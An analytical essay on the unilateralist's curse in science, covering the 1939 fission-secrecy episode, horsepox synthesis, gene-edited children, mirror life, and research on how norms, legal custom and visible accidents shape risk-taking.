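Individual laboratories have taken steps that many other scientists opposed. In 1939 a French team published results on nuclear fission that physicists elsewhere wanted to keep from Germany. In 2018 Canadian researchers published their method for making a relative of the smallpox virus, and later that year a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited children.

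### The fission secret

A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus may release more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each split releases enough neutrons, the process becomes a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and by 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

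Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that other scientists had split uranium. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised a cable if they agreed. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

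Only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. It reached the same result in the week that Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the Columbia papers. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked *Physical Review* to delay printing. He deferred to the group without changing his opinion, as Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend.

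Many others agreed to hold back. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and so did a group in Washington that was also studying fission. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, and the cooperating laboratories would exchange copies privately.

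Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because a news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect and that the group had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he preferred to publish. The American government's official history of the bomb, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, also attributes his refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

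Weart found several more reasons in the team's recollections. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for it. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

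The French had reason to doubt that every laboratory would keep the secret. If six laboratories each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all six keep it is 53%. In the basic model, the risk that someone else will act is no reason to act, because a laboratory's choice matters only if nobody else acts. In science, however, the first to publish gets the credit, so the French stood to lose it if they waited and others did not. They were in a race as well as a unilateralist situation, and they overestimated the number of competitors.

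In April the team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart says it prompted official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union, and concludes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". The damage is harder to judge than that suggests, because Germany never built a bomb and the paper also alerted Germany's enemies. Whether secrecy would have made the world safer depends on whose work it would have delayed most.

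Building a bomb also took several discoveries, so physicists still had findings to keep secret. In 1940 Columbia persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed towards plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb.

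That June two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related result without realising what it meant for weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks a committee of physicists controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. Breit needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every laboratory, as Szilard had.

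The war did more than the French paper to change the norm. As France was collapsing, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that the United States was now "essentially on a war basis".

### A relative of smallpox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and almost nobody today has immunity. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus, and research on it requires permission from a World Health Organization (WHO) committee.

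In 2017 news broke that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues had synthesised horsepox, which is related to smallpox but does not infect people. They published their work in January 2018. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argues that the paper made it easier to create smallpox and so to bypass the controls on the two official stocks.

It is unclear how many other groups could have done the same. Some virologists saw no major technical advance in the paper, which suggests that many could. But Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said it contained things he would not have known how to do. It is also unknown how many scientists had considered such an experiment and decided against it. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagines one scientist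 in a hundred pursuing work that the others would leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists has an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Evans's team wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine and to show that the synthesis was possible. Inglesby rejects the second reason because it would justify creating almost any new danger to prove that it exists. He thinks the vaccine was a weak reason too, since it would need years of expensive work that nobody seemed willing to fund. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own strain of horsepox. If the team had consulted more widely at the start, it might have found that the synthesis was unnecessary.

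Private gain may have played some part. The American biotechnology company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work, according to *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020).

Evans's university biosafety officers approved the work, and the team reported that it met the Canadian safety standard. But such reviews mainly guard against accidental infections, and the greatest danger here came from the published information. Evans sat on the WHO committee, yet the committee heard about the experiment only after he had finished it. He later suggested that the authorities might not have fully appreciated its significance. A scientist can therefore get the required permissions and still, in effect, decide alone if the reviewers are checking for a different danger.

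The unilateralist's curse also applied to publication. Several scientists asked the journal's publisher to reject the paper, but its internal committee approved it. Inglesby points out that a dangerous paper can be published even if many journals refuse it, because only one has to accept it. He wants the main review to take place before anyone funds or begins an experiment.

No known outbreak or attack has followed publication. But the information is still available, so the absence of harm so far is only weak evidence that publishing it was safe.

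Formal rules changed slowly. In July 2026, eight years after the horsepox paper, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for work that reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct agent, where serious harm to society could follow. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, traces it to decades of worry about dangerous pathogens escaping from laboratories, a worry that grew after Covid-19. The horsepox work probably contributed little to the policy. The policy would also do little to prevent similar work, because it operates mainly through American federal funding. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation, and Evans was a Canadian backed by a company.

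### The first gene-edited children

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He used Crispr, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. He edited three embryos that led to pregnancies, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025).

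Many laboratories had the skills to edit an embryo, and fertility clinics routinely transfer embryos to the womb. Others held back because of a widely shared view that the method was not ready. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes broad agreement among expert bodies that the science was too immature and the social consequences too uncertain. The benefit to the children was also small, because doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child.

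Editing an embryo with CRISPR could seriously harm the child. CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut badly. It may also change some of the embryo's cells and not others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure what changes the rest contain. The child may pass any mistake on to descendants. Little independent information about the health of the edited children has become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the editing hurt them.

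A Chinese court found He guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. China's guidelines already forbade editing embryos for reproduction, but no law made it a specific crime. In 2020 legislators made implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal punishable by up to seven years in prison. The new offence matches He's experiment so closely that his case almost certainly prompted it.

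The main American restriction predates He's announcement, so it was not a response to that scandal. For about a decade, Congress has added a paragraph to its annual spending bills that prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The restriction lapses unless Congress renews it every year.

### Companies that want to try again

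Interest in editing embryos continued after He Jiankui was punished. In 2025 three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were pursuing the technology or considering it. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, said in a WYSU report (2025) that people had been "burying our head in the sand" while the tools improved dramatically. Some of the newer tools change DNA without cutting both strands, which should reduce errors, though scientists have done little testing of them in human embryos.

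According to the Center for Genetics and Society, two of the companies soon failed because of money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight. Stein reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that by September 2026 the company was testing its technology on cells in New York.

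Preventive remains active. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was working towards an edited baby and might experiment abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The company denies this and describes its work as purely preclinical, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, openly suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and thought that a well-funded team could do it within two years. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

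The unilateralist's curse predicts a large gap between the most optimistic estimate and the typical one, but people also differ in their values. Berry argued that editing has almost no medical use, because most couples can test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and that its real purpose is enhancement, such as making children more intelligent. A 2019 analysis of nineteen genetic disorders gives some support to his medical claim. It found that editing might help in fewer than a dozen American births a year, although the need is larger in some other regions. An investor who wants to make children more intelligent will not change course after learning that few couples need editing to avoid disease.

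A company that one country bans from making heritable genetic changes in people can look for a more permissive country. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses some of the main editing tools, also prohibits this use in its written licences. That condition can apply abroad where the institute holds patents and is willing to enforce them, but it would not stop somebody who ignored the licence.

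Scientific opinion has moved only a little. The organisers of an international summit in 2023 concluded that nobody had yet shown heritable editing to be safe and effective. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise it, now thinks the technology is "getting there". If it does become safe, the case for restraint will depend mainly on which kinds of editing people consider acceptable, and the unilateralist's curse is much less relevant to that question.

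### Do identifiable victims explain the difference?

He Jiankui went to prison, while neither Joliot nor Evans faced any penalty. One possible reason is that He's experiment involved particular children, twins with pseudonyms and a birth story, while the possible victims of a future smallpox epidemic are unknown. People tend to care more about a specific person in danger than about a larger number of unknown people, which psychologists call the *identifiable victim effect*.

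But the cases differ in other ways. He Jiankui had defied official guidelines, and the court found that his team had forged ethical approval documents, whereas Evans had obtained his approvals. The law also closely regulates the treatment of patients, so prosecutors had an offence to charge He with, but no comparable offence covered publishing a paper on horsepox.

In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz, who remembered the alarm over horsepox, was struck that almost nobody seemed to notice. Neither synthesis had any known victims, so harm to people cannot explain why only horsepox made headlines. By 2020 synthesising a poxvirus was no longer new, and the world's attention was turning to Covid-19. Synthesising vaccinia also probably added less danger, since it is the virus in traditional smallpox vaccines and many laboratories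 already have it.

By June 2026 scientists had also edited human embryos at the single-cell stage without producing children. Some of their colleagues feared this would "open the floodgates", as Tangermann reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026), but that is a much milder reaction than the one He met. Whether children are born seems to matter a great deal, though not necessarily because people sympathise with them. Birth is also the point at which an editing error can harm someone and pass to later generations, so a regulator who cared only about risk would also draw the line at birth.

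Identifiable victims may therefore help to explain why China punished He so severely, but strict rules can also arise without them. American physicists censored themselves in 1940, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. Congress restricted embryo editing before any edited child existed, and Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments after a few harmless balloon launches.

### Mirror life

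Scientists have gone further with mirror life, holding back before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The main fear, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), is that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. It might also have few natural predators to limit its spread.

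Until recently, scientists saw mirror bacteria as an exciting goal. In February 2019, some thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* counts 38 scientists in the group that publicly warned against making them in December 2024. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding to stop. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group does not believe anyone is still actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

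Opinion on mirror life changed because scientists analysed the danger, although there had been no accident and nobody had been harmed. In February 2025, nearly a hundred experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks, according to the news site ECOticias. The American policy of July 2026 then barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms where serious harm could follow. No government has yet outlawed the research, Huxiu reports, and scientists disagree about whether a ban would be premature.

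This restraint has required fairly little sacrifice. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that mirror life was not yet feasible and that some scientists thought creating it would take more than ten years and a great deal of money. Nobody has had to give up a finished result, as Szilard asked Joliot to do. Researchers can also keep studying individual mirror molecules, which may lead to better medicines. That work could gradually make a whole organism easier to build, and *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in the journal *Nature* about where research should stop. Scientists therefore agree more widely about not creating a mirror organism, which nobody can yet do, than about limiting the research that leads to it.

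Acting early still has a large advantage. Szilard complained in 1935 that people would think precautions premature until it was too late to take any. Philosophers of technology now call a version of this problem the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to control at first, when people know little about its effects, but hard to control by the time they know more. The scientists who warned about mirror life accepted uncertainty about its effects in order to have more time to act. Their group also included well-known researchers, whereas the French in 1939 thought the secrecy plan came from two refugees with little standing.

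The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who helped issue the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". Unanimity will be harder to maintain if costs fall and more laboratories can make a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, followed by stronger government action. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* urges the United States to involve China from the start, because an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. This advice is sensible, given that fear of being beaten to publication helped to keep the French out in 1939.

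### The restraint that nobody records

Famous cases make groups look worse at restraint than they are. Joliot, Evans and He are well known because they went ahead. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea publishes nothing, so reporters have nothing to write about.

This distortion can be large. Suppose 200 dangerous experiments become possible, and each of five laboratories has a 2% chance of doing any given one. The laboratories will do about 19 of the experiments and avoid the other 181. If historians learn of every experiment that took place but only one in twenty of those that every laboratory avoided, they will know of 19 failures of restraint and 9 successes. They will conclude that restraint fails about two thirds of the time, when the true rate is about 10%.

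The distortion can also run the other way. Scientists may have left an experiment undone because they lacked the money or the skill, or never thought of it, rather than because they chose to avoid it. Some unilateral acts also escape notice. He Jiankui kept his experiment secret until the children had been born, and few people paid attention to the synthesis of vaccinia even after Tonix announced it.

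Physicists' restraint in 1940 is unusual because it left a record, in letters and withheld manuscripts. Weart pieced the story together decades later from private papers and interviews. We know about the scientists who gave up working on mirror life because they explained their decision in public to persuade others.

A better estimate would require a record of dangerous proposals that did not go ahead. The American policy of 2026 may produce part of that record. It creates an independent body to review proposals for potentially dangerous research on pathogens and requires the body to publish an annual report on its recommendations. If the reports include refusals, they will show how often review stops a proposed experiment. They will still omit work done without federal money and ideas that scientists abandoned before applying.

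## Why do norms follow common practice and not the boldest actor?

He Jiankui edited embryos against a norm that most of his colleagues accepted, and most of them still accepted it afterwards. One reason may be that people infer what a group approves of from what most of its members do, so a single exception changes little. American courts reason similarly when they judge a firm's care against the customs of its industry. Norms can still become more permissive, because bold actors can be easier to see than cautious ones and common practice can itself become riskier.

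### From "most people do it" to "most people approve"

In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran six online studies with 2,671 participants. People read short stories about behaviours such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. They rated each behaviour from 0 to 100 on several questions, including whether most people would approve of it. In five of the studies, they then answered some trivia questions, reread the stories and rated the behaviours again. The second version of each story included the detail that either 20% or 80% of the people in it were doing the same thing.

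The table shows how far the ratings moved, in standard deviations. It covers only behaviours that people tend to disapprove of, because ratings of the admirable ones were already close to the maximum.

| What participants rated | Change after learning that 80% do it | Change after learning that 20% do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether most people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
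| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.01 (could be chance) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behaviour was common strongly affected what people thought others approved of, but barely affected their own morals or plans. Across the studies, the 80% group's ratings of others' approval shifted by 24 to 30 points relative to the 20% group's, while their own intentions differed by 4 to 9 points.

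If these results carry over to professions and industries, a firm that does something no other firm does should hardly change its peers' beliefs about what is acceptable. But telling an actor who personally sees nothing wrong with a step that nobody else takes it may also do little to dissuade them. The studies measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and asked about familiar behaviours on which most participants already had views.

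Other experiments have found that people's own moral judgements do change. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on generous and selfish behaviour. Participants watched a game in which each player received money and chose how much to keep and how much to invest for the group's benefit. They always considered generosity more moral than selfishness, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017). But they judged either behaviour more moral, and less deserving of a fine, when most players chose it. The prevalence of selfishness also affected how willing participants were to spend their own money on punishing it.

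The results may differ because, in this game, what a choice means depends on how common it is. Keeping the money exploits the other players if they all invest, but it may only be a way to avoid exploitation if they all keep theirs too. Stealing a colleague's lunch does much the same harm however many people do it, and Deutchman and colleagues found no sign that participants became more tolerant of harmful acts themselves after learning they were common. A dangerous experiment seems more like stealing lunch, since the danger to outsiders does not shrink when other laboratories run it too.

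People also link "common" with "moral" in quicker judgements. In 2015 Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used the implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words into categories, and found that people strongly associate the two concepts. In further experiments, participants inferred approval from frequency and frequency from approval, and confused the two when recalling what they had read. Information about frequency influenced their own moral judgements.

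Surveys show the same pattern outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries in the European Values Study. Respondents rated how common and how justified they thought eight questionable behaviours were, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it more justified, and each person tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought most common. The association was somewhat stronger among less religious people, who may be less likely to take their moral views from a religious authority.

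*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, which found a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people considered 150 everyday behaviours. This strong correlation cannot show which causes which, because people may approve of what is common or do what others approve of. The experiments are therefore better evidence that frequency shapes judgement, though their effects on people's own morals are smaller and less consistent.

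Whose behaviour people observe also matters. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that participants' moral judgements depended much more on how common a behaviour was in their own group than in another. A maverick whom scientists regard as an outsider may therefore have even less influence on their norms, and may also care less about what those scientists consider normal.

### Why courts look to custom, and when they don't

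In most American accident cases, an injured person has to show that the defendant was negligent, that is, failed to take reasonable care. A company can defend itself by showing that it did what others in its industry do. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that Open Casebook quotes, treats this as evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find the company negligent.

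Custom deserves some weight because a widespread practice reflects the experience of many people. If most firms take a precaution, it is practical and a careful firm could easily have learned of it. But custom is a better guide to frequent accidents than to rare disasters, since most firms can go decades without one.

An entire industry can also be careless. The best-known American ruling on this is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), from the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Two tugs were towing barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges and their cargo. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather reports that would have warned them. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so these owners had followed common practice. Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper* explains that the court still held them liable, along with the owner of the barges, which were also unseaworthy.

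Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the precautions an industry commonly takes are usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that a firm has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other firm omits them too. Later courts have often quoted the passage, and Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists examples, including a 1999 Ohio case about a train derailment.

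Medicine was long a partial exception, because courts largely let doctors' customs define proper care. In 2024 the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" standard, under which customary practice counts but isn't binding, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. American law therefore starts from typical practice but allows a court to demand more. Informal norms have no judge to do this, so a group whose usual practice is too risky may need an outsider to point that out.

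### Strict liability for unusual dangers

American courts also favour common practice in another branch of accident law. Under *strict liability*, a person who causes harm must pay for it even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take care, but generally only if those activities are also uncommon. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

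In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) shows how broadly courts can interpret "common". Driving and hunting qualify because many people do them (17.7 million Americans hunted with firearms in 2015). An activity carried out by a single company can also qualify if it is present throughout a community, as a network of gas pipes is. Courts have found that operating a dam, storing petroleum, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks are common activities.

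Shavell thinks the exemption is a mistake. Suppose one person in a town does something dangerous to the neighbours, and strict liability would make that person act more safely. If many others take up the same activity, each of them is just as dangerous as the first, so the argument for strict liability applies to them all. Yet the exemption removes strict liability when accidents become frequent.

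In his account, strict liability has two advantages over negligence. It encourages precautions that a court could not easily assess, such as replacing an old crane before anyone can prove it needs replacing. It also discourages people from doing a dangerous activity too often, because they pay for the harm even when they are careful. A careful hunter would not have to pay under a negligence rule, so he would have no legal reason to hunt less.

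Defenders of the exemption worry that strict liability would discourage useful activities, and suggest that people are usually alert to familiar dangers. George Fletcher, a legal scholar, argued that strict liability suits only risks that one side imposes on the other, unlike the roughly equal risks that drivers impose on each other. Shavell finds none of these arguments persuasive, though he does not propose strict liability for collisions between drivers. On the roads, he is concerned with pedestrians and cyclists, who face much more danger from cars than they create.

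The exemption does not seem inevitable in accident law. Shavell found no other country that uses it. English courts, for instance, focus on whether the defendant created an unusually high risk. Shavell traces the American version to the first Restatement of Torts in 1938, whose advisers seem to have invented it, perhaps as a convenient way to limit strict liability.

When each actor in a group can cause a disaster, every additional actor makes it more likely that somebody will go too far. But if enough actors take up the activity, the exemption could lead a court to stop holding any of them strictly liable. Removing the exemption would only partly help, because a firm cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the firm is worth.

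### Ten firms with different limits

Suppose ten firms in the same field can each carry out projects that might cause a disaster for everyone. They agree on how dangerous each project is, but each firm has its own limit on the chance of disaster it will accept in a single project. The limits are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 20%.

If people in the field judge what is acceptable by typical practice, the norm will probably be near the median limit, 3%. If a project has a 10% chance of disaster, nine firms will refuse it, but the tenth, whose limit is 20%, will go ahead. The field as a whole therefore accepts any project with a risk of up to 20%, nearly seven times the median. If the boldest firm doubled its limit to 40%, the median would still be 3%, but the field would accept projects with up to twice the risk.

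These firms differ in how much risk they will accept, so this is not strictly the unilateralist's curse. But ten equally cautious firms could produce the same pattern if their estimates of the danger differed.

The boldest firm also matters a great deal when the firms carry out separate projects. Suppose each of the ten firms does one project at its own risk limit, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 41%. That would fall to 31% if the nine more cautious firms all halved their risks, and to 28% if only the boldest firm changed, cutting its risk to 3%. So a campaign to improve typical practice could succeed with nine of the ten firms and still reduce the overall risk less than persuading the boldest to behave like the others.

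The norm gives the tenth firm some reason to hold back too. Its employees, customers and investors may dislike being associated with an outlier, and after an accident, the other nine firms' greater caution would be evidence of its negligence. But these pressures may be weak if the firm expects a large profit, keeps its work secret or has little to lose in court. The others' restraint may even make the project more attractive by leaving the firm without competitors.

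Norms also give less guidance when there is no clear typical practice. Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose, and Polarized Norms*, where 1,203 Americans played a two-player game about contributing to a shared fund. Each player knew how contributions in the partner's group varied, but not what the partner would give. Some groups had the same average contribution but a different spread. In one kind of group, nearly everyone gave a similar amount. In another, the amounts varied widely, and in a third, most people gave either a lot or very little.

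Participants' contributions roughly matched the pattern they saw in the group, whether that was close together, spread out or concentrated at the extremes. Personal values also influenced behaviour more when the group's contributions were spread out or at the extremes. Part of the reason may be specific to the game, since players wanted to match a partner whose choice they could not see. Still, if the same holds for firms, a field where their limits vary widely would have both a bolder outlier and a weaker norm to restrain it.

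### When bold actors are easier to see

People usually see only some of what their group does, though the argument so far has assumed that they know what most members do. Woiczyk, in *Learning Norms from Repeated Observations*, describes four experiments with 2,104 participants in which the behaviour people saw most often was not that of the majority. This can happen when a few people act, or are seen, more often than everyone else.

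In the first experiment in Lau's *When "What We See" Becomes "What Most People Do"*, participants watched the arrival times of eight imaginary colleagues over several days. In one version, most colleagues came late, but the early ones appeared more often, so participants saw more early arrivals. 61% of participants thought arriving early was the norm, and 72% said they would do so themselves. Participants made the same mistake in a second experiment, where they divided real money after watching 34 decisions by eight people.

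The mistake has limits. In the third experiment, on how colleagues in a foreign country greet one another, participants followed the majority more often when the presentation made the majority's behavior easier to see. In the fourth, they tended to copy people of their own gender, whether or not they were the majority.

Restraint is often invisible, which is a serious problem for the claim that norms follow typical practice. Suppose seven cautious firms each announce one project a year and three bold firms each announce five. The bold firms are a minority, but they make 15 of the 22 announcements, or 68%. Someone who counts announcements instead of firms will conclude that boldness is normal.

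A single outlier can also distort people's view of a group by standing out. In experiments on punctuality and formal dress, observers gave an outlier too much weight when judging what the group did and approved of. This bias was weaker for more extreme outliers, especially in judgments of what the group approved of. A firm somewhat beyond its peers may therefore shift the norm more than one far beyond them. In the ten-firm example, the firm with a limit of 8% might change the others' standards more than the firm with a limit of 20%, even though the 20% firm sets the risk.

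### When others follow

A bold actor can also change typical practice by attracting imitators. Many people will do something only if enough others already do it, and the number required varies from person to person. Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, includes such thresholds in a mathematical model of cooperation and derives them from people's self-interest, moral concerns and feelings about sacrificing more or less than others.

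In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model of riots to show that small differences in thresholds, the number of others each person needs to see act first, can have large effects. Suppose the boldest of the ten firms will take a risky step alone, the second will follow once one firm has taken it, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will end up taking the step. But if the second firm needs to see two others go first, nobody follows the boldest firm, and the other nine keep their existing practice. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 firms to 4.6, so an observer who knew only the average could not have predicted whether the norm would collapse.

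In computer simulations by Lindstrom and colleagues, where simulated people judged behaviour to be more moral if it was common, norms stayed stable for long periods and then sometimes changed suddenly. Neuroscience News describes a related account in which people watch others until they have seen enough to adopt a norm, then largely ignore exceptions until a minority becomes large enough to change their minds. In both accounts, a lone maverick usually has little effect, but a norm that survives one maverick may not survive a second or third.

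How much imitation matters depends on the action. If one release of an organism does all the damage, imitators add no further harm. If each repetition carries a new risk, as with experiments on dangerous pathogens, a maverick who makes the practice normal could do much more harm through imitators than directly.

### How deviation becomes normal

Common practice can become riskier even when no bold actor sets an example. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets.

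Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and in the original design hot gas was never supposed to damage them. Engineers first found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the rings still had a margin of safety, and allowed flights to continue. When more shuttles returned safely with damaged rings, the engineers and managers treated the damage as an expected, acceptable risk. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged the advice, and managers at Thiokol withdrew it.

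Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and were not breaking rules to save time or money. Their shared idea of what was normal had changed through a series of small decisions that each seemed reasonable. Each decision differed little from the previous one, but over time they led far from the original design standard.

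The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 missions without a loss before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been 38%. With a 1% risk, it would have been 79%, so a clean record of that length is not enough to tell the two risks apart with much confidence.

In the ten-firm example, suppose the typical firm starts with a limit of 3% and raises it by a tenth after every year without an accident. After ten such years it will accept 7.8%, and after twenty just over 20%, which only the boldest firm accepted at the start. If it does one project a year at its limit, it has a 61% chance of getting through the first ten years without an accident of its own. Most firms would therefore more than double their risk without seeing any direct evidence that this was dangerous,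 even though the norm followed typical practice the whole time.

Vaughan studied a case that ended in disaster, so the gradual change is easy to see in hindsight. Engineers also accept many small anomalies that turn out to be harmless. Norms can become stricter too. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compared its results with data from twenty years earlier and found that people had become more tolerant of everyday behaviour overall, but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts.

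## Do visible accidents make norms and rules stricter?

Common practice can drift towards danger during years without accidents, as it did at NASA, and a visible accident might reverse that drift. Researchers have mainly used experiments to study how danger affects informal norms, and voting records to study how disasters affect laws. In the experiments, people agreed more closely on how to behave when a shared loss was more likely. In the US Congress, disasters led to tougher bills but did not make the average member more willing to vote for them.

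### Thirty days under threat

*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports a 30-day online experiment with 286 people in Spain. On 28 of those days, participants joined new groups of six and received 100 points each. Without talking to each other, they decided how many points to put into a common pot. They didn't get these points back, just as people don't get back money spent on flood defences. If the group put in at least 300 points, its members kept whatever they had left. If it put in less, they risked losing the rest of that day's points too, with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.6, and everyone knew which.

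If all six contribute an equal share of the threshold, which is 50 points, each is sure to keep 50. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 10 points under the higher risk and 40 under the lower one. Contributing is better for the group in both cases, but by a much wider margin when the risk is higher.

Each day, participants also predicted how much the others would pay and how much the others thought people ought to pay. These predictions correspond to a descriptive and an injunctive norm. Szekely and colleagues used them to calculate norm strength, which is the product of three scores:

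- *Consistency* is how closely the group members' expectations agree.
- *Accuracy* is how well those expectations match what the others do and believe.
- *Specificity* is how narrow a range of behaviour people have in mind.

Norm strength averaged 0.80 under high risk and 0.72 under low risk, compared with the 0.42 that random answers would give. People contributed an average of 52 points under high risk and 48 under low risk. This small difference mattered because the averages fell on either side of the 50 points needed from each person. Under high risk, 75% of groups reached the threshold, compared with 48% under low risk.

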